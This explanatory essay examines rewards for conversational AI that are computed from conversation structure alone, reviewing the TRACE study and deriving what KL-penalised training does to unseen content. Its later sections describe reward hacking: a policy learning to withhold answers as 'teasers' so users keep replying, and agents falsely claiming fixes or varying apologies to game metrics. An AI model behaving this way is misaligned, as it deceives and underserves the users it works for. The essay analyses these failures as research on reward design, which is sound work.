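# Rewarding conversational AI on interaction structure instead of content

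## What is a reward that sees only the structure of a conversation?

A structural reward is a number that a program computes from the form of a conversation, for use in training a conversational AI system. Form means the number of turns, the length of each message, the time between messages, and how far the topic moved. The reward does not depend on what the messages say or whether that is true, useful or harmful. A reply that gives the right dose of a medicine and one that gives a dangerous dose get the same reward if they are equally long, equally fast and equally close in topic to the question.

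Measuring conversations this way predates today's chatbots. In 1997, when dialogue systems were mostly telephone services for things like train times, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed predicting users' satisfaction ratings from task success and from measures such as turn counts. Training on form alone is a newer idea. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, built a reward called TRACE from the timing of a dialogue and the movement of its topic, and found that it predicts satisfaction about as well as a language model that reads the whole transcript. They did not train a system on it. Doing so would raise a fairly uncomfortable question about what the system would learn, because training puts direct pressure only on what the reward measures.

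### Reward, policy and penalty

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. The rule that picks the actions is called the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. It can switch the heater on or off, and it earns 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The switching is random at first, but after many rounds of trial and error the policy becomes something sensible, such as heating whenever the room is below 70°F. The reward depends only on the temperature, so a policy that held the room at 70°F with every window open would still earn the maximum reward.

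For a conversational agent, the policy is a language model and the action is its next message. Developers commonly train such models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies, a second model learns from the comparisons to score new replies, and the policy trains against those scores. Lambert explains that in the standard version, an episode is one prompt and one reply, and the reply does not affect the next prompt. A developer who wants to reward what the user does after the reply must therefore get the user's next turn from live users, old logs or a second program that plays the user.

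Reward alone makes a risky training target, since the policy may come to exploit the scoring model's mistakes. That is the reason *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for adding a penalty. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, the reference policy, and charge the new policy for moving away from it. The charge is a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, multiplied by a constant β, so that training maximises:

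average reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

The KL term is the average logarithm of how many times likelier each text has become, taken over the texts the policy now produces. If the reference policy gives a certain reply one time in a hundred and the trained policy gives it one time in ten, each appearance of that reply contributes the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point, even when moving away would increase its reward. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a text is true, so a false sentence that the reference policy would readily have written adds almost nothing to the penalty.

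### Text as a direction

Turn counts and delays can be measured directly, but measuring how far the topic moved requires embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network, the encoder, computes from a text. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of an arrow in a space of many dimensions, where arrows for texts on similar topics point in similar directions. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they point in opposite directions. *SPASM* (2026), a paper on simulating dialogues between personas, uses cosine distance to measure drift. It notes that the length of the arrows makes no difference and that, when both have length one, the cosine distance is half the square of the straight-line distance between their tips.

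A conversation then traces a path, called its embedding trajectory, with one point for each turn. A program can measure how large the steps are, whether the path doubles back, and how far it ends from the user's original goal. These measurements track topic more closely than meaning. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual definition of similarity in this field rests mainly on topic and leaves out features such as negation.

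### Who sets the signal?

Some structural measures are agent-side signals, which the agent can set by itself, such as the length of its replies, how long it takes to reply and how much it repeats itself. Even these need careful definition. Gooding and Grefenstette measure repetition as the average similarity between all pairs of the model's replies. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a study of long conversations between language models, instead measures the embedding similarity between each agent's consecutive turns, and also counts overlapping words. It reports that the wording grew more repetitive over time while the embedding similarity stayed flat or fell. A penalty on one kind of repetition might therefore do little to reduce the other.

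User-side signals depend on what the person does next, such as whether they reply or leave, how much they write, and how long they wait. Extra equipment can add signals such as gaze. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses reading time and gaze while people compare two replies, and finds that they tend to spend more time on the one they like. But user-side signals are hard to interpret, partly because silence is ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a satisfied user who doesn't copy the answer. It is also impossible to know from a measure alone whether more of it is good. When Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed logs of a coding assistant at Google, conversations in which the developers' messages had a negative tone lasted about 10 turns, against about 6 for positive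 ones and 4 for neutral ones. A product team that counts turns as engagement would reward longer conversations, while this evidence suggests penalizing them.

Relational signals compare one turn with another, or with a goal. In many cases, whoever takes the later turn controls these signals, even though they look like a property of the whole exchange. The user's prompt is fixed by the time the model answers, so the model alone determines the distance between that prompt and its reply. The user then determines the distance between that reply and the next prompt. An average over all the steps in the path combines the distances the model controls with those the user controls.

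The labels show who takes an action, but the other party may have helped cause it. In *Parameters for Quantifying the Interaction with Spoken Dialogue Telephone Services*, Möller lists durations, delays and words per turn separately for system and user, but warns that nobody can separate the two sides' influences because each side's behaviour affects the other's.

The distinction between agent-side and user-side signals matters because it determines how a policy can earn more reward. If long replies are rewarded, the policy can write them without involving anyone else. To earn a reward for the user sending another message, it has to influence what the user does. It can do that by being helpful, or by giving half an answer so that the user has to ask for the rest. When an agent-side signal goes wrong, the result tends to be bad text, but a user-side signal that goes wrong can lead the policy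 to put pressure on the user.

### Three meanings of "ignores content"

Gooding and Grefenstette call their signal content-agnostic. That phrase can describe at least three arrangements, and they differ in how much content gets in.

In the strictest version, the program that computes the reward never reads the text. It counts turns, characters and seconds, and would work just as well if every word were replaced by a row of x's. Möller observes that instruments can usually extract this surface form from logs without human help, while a person has to transcribe and annotate anything to do with meaning. ITU-T (2005), the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, published standard definitions for a set of parameters to be taken from logs of spoken dialogue.

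A looser version embeds the text and keeps only the distances between embeddings. The encoder processes every word, and the distances retain some of the content in the form of topic. An answer about cricket will probably be far from a question about mortgages, and its score will reflect that. But a small distance doesn't establish that an answer about mortgages is correct.

Developers can also fit a scoring function over form to human ratings. They collect satisfaction ratings for a sample of conversations, find the weights that best predict those ratings from structural measures, and use the predictions from then on. The raters knew what the system had told them, so their opinion of the content influenced the weights to the extent that good content and a certain form went together in that sample. New content has no such influence once the weights are set. Walker and colleagues already presented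 it as an advantage that nobody needs to collect more ratings after the fit.

Their own formula is not purely structural. It scores a dialogue as weighted task success minus weighted costs, such as the number of utterances, after putting all the measures on a common scale. Task success depends on content because it measures whether the right departure city, arrival city and time got across, allowing for lucky guesses. In an illustration with invented data for 16 users, the fitted score was 0.40 × task success − 0.78 × repair utterances (turns spent sorting out a misunderstanding). The total number of utterances dropped out of the formula, partly because it was so closely correlated with repairs (0.91). The formula would become a structural reward if it left out task success and kept only costs that a program can measure without interpreting the words.

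TRACE combines all of these arrangements. Its timings and turn counts need no text, but its distances need an encoder. A random forest (an average over many decision trees) fitted to ratings turns these features into one predicted satisfaction score.

### Four turns on a circle

A toy example shows what information remains after the embedding step. Its embeddings have two dimensions instead of hundreds, so each turn is a point on a circle. A user asks how to get limescale out of a kettle, the model suggests vinegar, the user asks how much, and the model starts explaining what limescale is made of instead of answering.

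| Turn | Angle | Embedding | Distance from previous turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, first prompt | 0° | (1, 0) | none |
| Model, first reply | 30° | (0.866, 0.5) | 0.134 |
| User, second prompt | 40° | (0.766, 0.643) | 0.015 |
| Model, second reply | 100° | (−0.174, 0.985) | 0.5 |

Each distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between neighbouring turns. The last step covers 60°, so its distance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The mean of the three steps is 0.216, which Gooding and Grefenstette would call the conversation's volatility. The model's distance from the user's prompt rises from 0.134 in the first exchange to 0.5 in the second, and by their definitions a rising trend means the model is losing relevance. The model accounts for nearly all the movement, with two steps that total 0.634, compared with 0.015 for the user's single step. If the reward favoured low volatility, the model could lower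 the mean to 0.05 by repeating the user's second question word for word.

The second reply could have two versions, both placed at 100°. One says that limescale is mostly calcium carbonate, which is true, and the other says that it is mostly table salt, which is false. Both versions give the same numbers in the table, so any score computed from those numbers is also the same.

Real encoders won't put the two at exactly the same point, but they can put contradictory texts remarkably close together. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to how encoders learn a word's meaning from the words around it, which a negation leaves largely intact. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grant funding and a copy with two harmless words added have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98. *Similarity Gates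 Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audits software that uses such similarities to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. An instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness, rewritten as an instruction to administer it, scored 0.9608, a cosine distance of about 0.04.

Embeddings contain more than topic. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine encoder set-ups ranked a random pair correctly 79 to 90 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A good encoder might well place the two kettle replies at different angles. But this only helps to establish that the replies conflict. The distances between turns can't show which reply is true, because that depends on facts about limescale.

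### Why anyone wants such a reward

Much of the appeal of a reward based only on structure is that other feedback is scarce. In the Google logs, Nam and colleagues found that developers had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent. They turned instead to analysing the tone of the developers' messages, which yielded a usable signal on about 8 percent of interactions. Structural data is available for every conversation, since each has a length and every message after the first comes after some delay.

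Structural measures can be available without being informative. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) studied a health-coaching chatbot and found that users' ratings had a correlation of −0.18 with response time and 0.07 with message length, so either measure alone accounts for at most a few percent of the variation in ratings. That is a good reason to combine many measures, as TRACE does.

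Structural rewards also save computation. Counting turns takes almost none, and embedding a message takes far less than having a large language model judge the transcript. Developers also like a reward to be dense, arriving at many points along the way instead of once at the end, because this makes it easier to work out which action earned it. Gooding and Grefenstette present TRACE as a possible dense reward. Lengths and distances exist at every turn, but the TRACE score comes once per conversation, so a developer would still have to divide it among the turns.

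Finally, they call the signal "inherently privacy-preserving" because the reward model works from the geometry and never receives the words. But someone has to run the words through an encoder first, and the resulting distances may still reveal something about them.

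## How well does a conversation's structure predict the user's satisfaction?

The main result of Gooding and Grefenstette's paper on TRACE is that, given two conversations a user had rated differently, a model using only structural measures picked the higher-rated one about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A language model that read the transcripts scored 70 percent, and a combination of the two scored 80. The 68 percent result looks solid, at least for the kind of conversation in the study. The similarity between the structural model's score and the language model's is harder to interpret, and some of the gain from combining them may simply come from tied scores.

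### Thirty measurements

A crowdsourcing service collected about 2,100 conversations between volunteers or paid participants and a "situated" assistant, which has some access to the user's surroundings. In the paper's sample dialogue, the assistant tries to identify which sitcom episode the user is watching. Participants chose a task category from a list, described their goal in their own words, and rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale. The conversations averaged 8.7 turns and the transcripts stop at ten, so TRACE has not been tested on long conversations.

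Gooding and Grefenstette list 30 features that were statistically significant in at least one of their analyses. They sort the features into four groups, and the table gives one from each. M and U stand for the embeddings of the model's and the user's turns, T for a turn by either, G for the embedding of the stated goal, and d for cosine distance.

| Group | Feature | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficiency and repetition | Highest similarity between two model replies | max of 1 − d(Mᵢ, Mⱼ), for i ≠ j |
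| Temporal dynamics | Unevenness of the pauses | median of the absolute differences between each gap and the median gap |
| Semantic cohesion and relevance | User's average distance from the model's last reply | average of d(Uᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁), for i > 1 |
| Goal orientation | Goal convergence ratio | d(last T, G) ÷ min of d(Mᵢ, G) |

Suppose the pauses in a conversation last 2, 3, 3, 4 and 20 seconds. The median is 3, the differences from it are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 17, and the median difference is 1. By this measure the conversation had a steady rhythm, even though the user may mainly remember the 20-second wait. The goal convergence ratio is the last turn's distance from the goal divided by the distance of the model's closest reply. If those distances are 0.5 and 0.2, the ratio is 2.5.

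The random forest turns these numbers into a predicted rating. Each tree splits the training conversations by one feature after another, such as whether they have more than eight turns, until it reaches a small group, then predicts that group's average rating. The effect of one feature can therefore depend on another, unlike in Walker and colleagues' weighted sum.

### Choosing between two conversations

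Gooding and Grefenstette tested the forest on each of 76 eligible users by training it on all the other users and predicting ratings for that user's conversations. "Eligible" presumably means that the user had given at least two different ratings, so that each test pair compares two conversations by the same person. There were 5,423 such pairs, about 71 per user, and a model got a pair right if it gave the higher score to the conversation with the higher rating.

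| Model | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across users |
|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 68.20% | 16.10 |
| Language model reading the transcript | 70.04% | 20.14 |
| Both combined | 80.17% | 17.10 |

The standard deviation across the 76 users was 16.1 points, which gives a standard error of about 1.8, so the structural model scored about ten standard errors above chance. Its training data included nothing from the users it was tested on, so it can't have succeeded by memorising their habits. Users rated their own conversations, which is a strength because outsiders are poor at guessing those ratings.

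Accuracy varied a lot between users. For a user one standard deviation below the mean, the structural model was right 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Some of the variation must be noise from users with few pairs. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that modelling all users jointly tends to suppress minority preferences, and a single forest for all users is a joint model of this kind.

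Accuracy also varied by task. The structural model was more accurate than the language model in brainstorming (74.4 percent to 67.5) but less accurate in accessibility support (70.6 to 75.1). Gooding and Grefenstette suggest that the flow of a conversation matters more in open-ended work, and that users with a practical task are more likely to say outright whether they are satisfied. That seems plausible, but only 176 of the conversations were brainstorming, and the paper gives no margin of error for either comparison.

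The structural model and the language model made different choices on 38.7 percent of pairs. Gooding and Grefenstette conclude that structure and text are "fundamentally orthogonal signals". "Orthogonal" is a little strong, because two models with these accuracies would disagree on about 43 percent of pairs if their errors were completely independent. Still, the structural measurements take fairly little computation and involve no judgement of what anyone said, and they captured a good deal about how people felt, including some information that the language model missed.

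### A fitted model against an unfitted one

Gooding and Grefenstette trained the forest on hundreds of ratings of the same assistant by the same kind of participant, but they only prompted the language model. They gave it the transcript and some questions to consider, such as whether the user had to struggle, and had it return a whole number from 1 to 5. They tried several prompts and kept the best. Their comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of using form instead of content from the effect of fitting a model to the ratings. To separate the two, they would have needed a text model fitted to the same ratings.

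Two other studies suggest that fitting a model to the data matters. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT dialogues in which the users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Models had to detect this dissatisfaction from the user's next message. They were scored by the area under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing would score 17.8 percent, the share of dissatisfied messages. GPT-5.1, working from a prompt, scored 25.9 percent. BERT-small, a tiny language model by current standards, scored 33.1 percent after training on part of the data.

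*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra et al., 2025) found a smaller gap in the same direction with OpenHands, a coding agent. A random forest fitted to 15 features of a session predicted users' ratings with a correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.23 for the best of three language models that read the whole session without any fitting. The features are not purely structural, since they include the sentiment of the user's messages and whether the agent had misunderstood its instructions. In both studies, the winning model was fitted to ratings or labels from the same population, so a text model fitted the same way might well have beaten TRACE.

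In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues trained reward models directly on 186,000 instances of user feedback extracted from chatbot logs.

The structural model also had information that the language model lacked, including timings and the user's stated goal. Ten of the 30 listed features need that goal. When Gooding and Grefenstette tried giving the goal to the language model too, its predictions got slightly worse. Relying on a stated goal is a problem in deployment, because people don't normally write down what they want from a conversation before they start one. A developer could substitute the first prompt or drop those ten features, but the published accuracy is for a model that had the stated goal.

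The lack of a significant difference (p = 0.24) does not show that the two models are equally good. If that figure comes from the paired test across users that the paper describes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the language model's lead runs from about −1 to +5 points, so it could be slightly worse than the structural model or noticeably better.

### Ties

The language model could only give whole-number ratings, so it could easily give a 2 to both conversations in a pair that the user had rated 2 and 3, leaving neither ranked higher. The forest averages over many trees, so its predictions are decimals and should rarely tie. Gooding and Grefenstette do not report how they scored ties or how they built the combined model, and either could make a large difference to the 80 percent.

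Tie-breaking alone could explain the combined model's whole gain of 10.1 points, if ties counted as mistakes and the combined model kept the language model's ranking, using the structural score only to break ties. If the structural score gets 68.2 percent of the tied pairs right, as it does overall, ties on 15 percent of pairs would be enough, since 0.15 × 68.2 is about 10.2. A scorer that used all five numbers equally often would give two random conversations the same number 20 percent of the time, and an uneven spread would raise that figure. Ties should be rarer among pairs that users rated differently, but a rate of 15 percent would still be unsurprising.

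Tie-breaking explains less of the gain if each tie earned half a point, the average for a coin toss. Breaking ties would then add only about 18 points per hundred tied pairs, and the language model would have to tie on 56 percent of pairs to account for the full 10.1-point gain. If it tied on 30 percent, tie-breaking would supply about 5.5 of those points. These estimates probably slightly overstate tie-breaking's contribution, because tied pairs are likely to be close calls on which the structural score does worse than usual.

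If we instead assume there were no ties, exactly one model is right whenever the two disagree about a pair. From the published figures, both models must then have been right on roughly 50 percent of pairs and both wrong on 12 percent, and they must have disagreed on the remaining 39 percent. A combined model that followed them whenever they agreed would have to be right on 79 percent of the disagreements to reach 80 percent accuracy. It might do so by weighing the size of each model's margin, but that would be hard, since the language model, the more accurate of the two, was right on only 52 percent of the disagreements.

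This would be easy to test. Averaging several scores from the language model, or having it compare the two transcripts side by side, would remove most of the ties.

### How well can anyone infer satisfaction from a log?

Gooding and Grefenstette motivate their work with a finding from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used automated classifiers to study a large sample of conversations. Agreement between text-based classifiers and human satisfaction ratings was marginal, which Chatterji and colleagues attribute to "the inherent difficulty of inferring the user's latent satisfaction from text alone". A critical blog post by Thoughtful Technologist, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, points out that the validation used only 149 conversations and that the human annotators barely agreed with one another about interaction quality (their kappa was 0.13,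 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Even an excellent classifier would have agreed poorly with ratings that unreliable.

Annotators can agree with each other and still misjudge how satisfied users were. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares et al., 2026) studied an Alexa assistant for cooking and home repairs. Three people read 100 conversations and rated each one from the user's point of view. Their ratings correlated at 0.70 with each other but only 0.24 with the users' own ratings. The readers were also stricter, averaging 2.7 against the users' 3.4. This supports the idea behind TRACE, that a transcript leaves out much of what it was like to be in the conversation.

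Structure predicted ratings only weakly in that study. Among 39 behavioural features across about 5,000 rated conversations, the user's progress through the recipe or repair correlated most strongly with ratings, at only 0.26. The user's response time had a correlation of −0.06. The Alexa system could log progress because it moved through fixed stages, which an open-ended chatbot does not have.

These correlations can be converted only roughly into percentages like TRACE's. If predictions and ratings follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the chance of ranking a random pair correctly is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. The correlation of 0.29 that Chen and colleagues obtained for their coding agent then corresponds to about 59 percent. TRACE's 68 percent looks strong next to that, even allowing for its easier test. The test leaves out pairs with equal ratings and, if both conversations in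 a pair come from the same user, doesn't compare a generous rater with a harsh one.

Some of the difference may come from where the conversations took place. When Ferreira and colleagues compared their Alexa logs with a crowdsourced dataset of similar tasks, messages averaged 2.9 words from real users and 12.8 from crowdworkers. Complex requests appeared in 8.8 percent of the real interactions and 47.5 percent of the crowdsourced ones. TRACE measures how long users spend on their messages and how far the topic moves between turns, though it doesn't count words. Both measures could easily differ when people are doing their own tasks, so a forest fitted to crowdsourced conversations might do considerably worse on ordinary ones. On the other hand, crowdsourcing avoids the bias that comes from letting people choose whether to rate. Only about 5 percent of the coding sessions received a rating,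 and Chen and colleagues found that those sessions contained more user messages than the rest.

Participants in the TRACE study were also fairly dissatisfied. Average satisfaction in the six task categories ranged from 2.42 for troubleshooting to 2.77 for brainstorming, below the neutral midpoint of 3. Gooding and Grefenstette reasonably argue that, because these averages are similar, the forest was not just recognising the type of task. But such low averages also suggest that much of the test was telling bad conversations from mediocre ones. Signs of a breakdown, such as repeated apologies, may be easier to detect from structure than the difference between a good answer and an excellent one.

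There is independent evidence that abrupt changes in a user's behaviour contain information. In one of the ChatGPT dialogues, for example, a user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop and then replied to the result with only "SHORTER". Saito and colleagues tested a method for detecting unusual embeddings. It scored 20.0 percent with the user's latest message alone and 32.8 percent with the previous message as well, about the same as their small fitted text model. Adding the previous message to the fitted model raised its score only from 33.1 to 33.2 percent. The differences are uncertain with so few dialogues, but they give little support to the view that a change between messages reveals something a fitted text model cannot get from the latest message.

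A user may also change topic without being dissatisfied. One user in the same dataset received advice on a search function and moved on to a different piece of code, which the language model wrongly classified as dissatisfaction. Nam and colleagues' labelling rules for the logs of Google's coding assistant put a completely unrelated question under "cannot judge". A distance between embeddings has no equivalent of that label, and it will be large whether the user has given up or has got what they wanted and moved on.

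### From ranking to training

Gooding and Grefenstette define TRACE as a reward function and ask whether people would like the conversations better if a system were trained to maximise it, but they measure how well it ranks conversations that have already happened. Although a reward that failed this test would be a poor choice for training, passing is much weaker evidence that a reward is a good choice, because nobody in those conversations was trying to get a high score.

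Many structural features of a finished conversation are symptoms of whatever made the user satisfied or dissatisfied. Chen and colleagues inspected 20 coding sessions with low ratings and found users growing frustrated as they spent many turns on failed tests and missing software. These failures caused both the extra messages and the low ratings, so the number of messages is a useful predictor of satisfaction. An agent trained to reduce that number could fix the failures, but it could also falsely claim to have fixed them or be so unhelpful that the user gives up. Sessions with GPT-5 had 32 percent fewer user messages than sessions with Claude Sonnet 4, but users rated them lower. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that people often abandoned the work earlier.

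The sitcom dialogue has the same problem. The assistant fails to identify the episode and apologises twice in similar words, which raises its repetition score. Repetition is a good sign of trouble in this dialogue, but if developers trained the assistant to lower that score, it could learn to vary its apologies, and the user would still not know which episode was on.

Training also leads a policy to produce conversations unlike those the random forest learned from. The forest can only average ratings from its training set, so its trees sort a new kind of conversation into an existing group and assign that group's rating. The 68 percent accuracy was an average over conversations with one assistant that had never trained on TRACE. A policy trained on TRACE would learn to produce the conversations the forest scores highest, including those it overrates, and the accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't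 show how many it overrates.

Training a policy on TRACE and asking new users to rate it could settle this. No such experiment seems to have appeared by early December 2026, nor has a replication or a revised version of the paper. Two unrelated papers with the same name are easy to mistake for one because they used their scores to train models. One *TRACE* (2026) divides credit among the turns of an agent working on a long task, and the other *TRACE* (2026) scores the structure of arguments in a model's written reasoning. Both also rewarded the model for getting the final answer right.

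## What happens to content that the reward cannot see?

If a developer trained a policy on form alone, with a KL penalty, and reached the exact optimum, the mix of contents within each form would stay as it was in the reference policy. Only the mix of forms would change. Within each form, training would neither favour true statements nor work against them. Average accuracy could still change substantially, because some forms were more accurate than others to begin with.

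This reassurance fails for user-side signals, because users react to what they read. It also depends on training reaching the optimum, which real training does only approximately, if at all.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference policy gives reply y, π(y) the probability under the new policy, and r(y) the reward. In these symbols, the penalised objective is:

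Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The probabilities must add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) handles that constraint in the standard way, by adding a multiplier λ, and then sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β (log[π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant that is the same for every reply. Taking exponentials gives the optimum:

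π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds a popular training method on this well-established formula and states it separately for each prompt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Under that interpretation, a reward for length provides no evidence about whether a response is true.

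To see what happens to content, compare two replies. Z cancels, leaving

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β)

If the two replies earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. Training therefore doesn't change how likely a true reply is relative to a false one with the same form.

### Rewarding long replies

Suppose the reference policy's replies to a prompt are short or long, and correct or wrong, with the invented probabilities below. A reply earns 1 if it is long and 0 if it is short, and β is 0.5. Each long reply's probability is then multiplied by exp(1/0.5), about 7.39, and all the probabilities are divided by their new total, 3.56, so they sum to one.

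| Reply | Reference | After multiplying | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.127 |
| Short, wrong | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.042 |
| Long, correct | 0.20 | 1.478 | 0.416 |
| Long, wrong | 0.20 | 1.478 | 0.416 |

The share of long replies rises from 40 to 83 percent. Short replies are still right 75 percent of the time and long ones 50 percent, but because the policy now writes more long ones, its overall accuracy falls from 65 to 54 percent. A smaller β would lower accuracy further, though never below 50 percent, the accuracy of the long replies.

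The drop in accuracy comes entirely from the reference policy's existing behavior. If the developer had rewarded short replies instead, accuracy would have risen to 73 percent by the same calculation, with a ceiling of 75 percent. A structural reward can therefore improve accuracy by steering the policy towards forms in which it was already reliable, but it can't make the policy more reliable within any form.

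The penalty discourages any change in accuracy, including an improvement. If the trained policy learned to get 90 percent of its long replies right instead of 50, its reward would stay the same and its penalty would rise by about 0.15. The penalty would rise by the same amount if the policy learned to get 90 percent of them wrong.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the same formula for any reward that is either 0 or 1, and warns that the effect of β depends on the model. For a model to earn the reward 90 percent of the time, β has to be about 0.23 if the reference policy earns it 10 percent of the time, and about 0.45 if the reference policy earns it half the time. A developer who copies β from another project won't know in advance how far the mix of forms will shift.

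The result holds for each prompt separately, so figures pooled over many prompts can mislead. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 10 percent long replies and 90 percent accuracy at either length, and half are hard, with 70 percent long replies and 40 percent accuracy at either length. Training with the same reward and β does not change accuracy on any prompt. But someone who checked only the long replies would think the model had improved, because their accuracy rises from 46 to 56 percent as a larger share of them answer easy prompts.

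Rewards built from embeddings still depend slightly on content, because the encoder captures some of it. Suppose the true and the false reply about limescale differ in reward by 0.04 only because of where the encoder happens to place them. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the higher-reward reply by exp(0.4), or about 1.5. At β = 0.01, it multiplies them by about 55. Weakening the penalty can thus turn a small, arbitrary difference between embeddings into a strong preference for one claim over the other.

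### When the user determines the reward

When the reward depends on what the user does, such as whether they reply, the same message m from the policy can earn different rewards. The derivation therefore uses V(m), the average reward for m over the user's possible reactions. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, because the penalty applies only to what the policy writes, and the best policy is proportional to π₀(m) × exp(V(m)/β). *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the optimum in this form, in terms of each action's expected payoff.

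V(m) depends on content because users decide whether to reply partly based on what they have read. Suppose 30 percent of users reply to a complete answer and 70 percent reply to a teaser, which holds back the useful part. Teasers make up 10 percent of the reference policy's answers, and each user reply earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a teaser by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55. The share of teasers rises from 10 percent to about 86 percent, and the reply rate rises from 34 to 64 percent. The policy therefore learns to withhold information in most of its answers, even though the reward is computed without using the text.

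The teaser rate depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. With the β of 0.5 from the first example, it would reach only about 20 percent. The rate also depends on the training method. If the developer fine-tuned the model on reference conversations in which the user replied, without any reinforcement learning, 21 percent of the examples would contain teasers (0.07 out of 0.34), and the model would learn roughly that rate. Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty would produce a much higher rate.

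The reward is neutral between answers that users can't tell apart. If a wrong dose and a right one look equally convincing, users reply to both at the same rate, so the reward doesn't change how often the model gives one relative to the other. But if users come back to complain about obvious mistakes, rewarding replies makes those mistakes more common. Content affects the reward through what the user does next, which is only loosely related to what is good for the user.

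Rare behaviours are the hardest to anticipate. If teasers started at 0.1 percent instead of 10, they would reach only 5 percent at β = 0.1, but halving β to 0.05 would raise them to 75 percent. A developer who read a few hundred ordinary replies beforehand would probably not see any teasers. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar case, in which a scoring model overrates a set of rare bad outputs. The model's average error on ordinary samples is tiny because the bad outputs are rare, but strong optimisation concentrates on those outputs.

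They also ask how many expert labels it would take to catch the problem if each label corrected only the score of its own output. For 1,000 equally likely bad outputs that together make up 1 percent of replies, their theorem implies that 180,000 labels on ordinary samples would very probably not be enough. Fewer than 20,000 would be enough if the developer sampled more heavily from the outputs that training might come to favour. The assumption that each label corrects only one output is pessimistic, since real scoring models generalise from corrections, but the basic difficulty also applies to TRACE.

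### What real training does to the mix

The derivation assumes that the probability of each reply can be adjusted separately. In a neural network, the same parameters produce all the replies to all the prompts, so making long replies to one question more likely may change the model's replies to another. The network might also be unable to reach the exact optimum.

Dymetman shows how badly that can go with a deliberately limited model. It generates sequences of three symbols, choosing each symbol based only on the one before, and earns 1 when the first and last match. Nine sequences earn the reward. At β = 0.2, three of them, each a single symbol repeated, make up 97 percent of the model's output, although the ideal policy would have given the other six nearly half of the total. At β = 0.1, one sequence alone makes up 97 percent. A large language model isn't limited in this way, but Dymetman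 argues that any such model can more easily memorise one rewarded text than cover all of them in the right proportions. If that happened with the long replies above, the 50 percent floor would no longer mean much for an individual prompt, because the policy might settle on a single reply that could be either right or wrong.

Some developers leave out the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to recent large-scale training runs that succeeded without one, and describes the penalty as a last resort that limits the damage from a bad reward but does not fix the reward itself. Without the penalty, a policy that writes only long replies scores 1 whether all, some or none of them are true, so how many end up true depends on the path that training takes.

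Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive that path for an idealised learner that adjusts one number per outcome. The logarithm of the ratio between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is how far its reward exceeds the current average. Two long replies have the same a, so the likelier one pulls ahead. Suppose the policy starts with 60 percent short replies (treated as one outcome), 15 percent long correct replies and 25 percent long wrong ones. By the time long replies reach 99 percent of the total, this equation has raised the wrong share of them from 62.5 percent to about 88. The reward never distinguished the two. Had the correct replies started out ahead, they would have gained in the same way.

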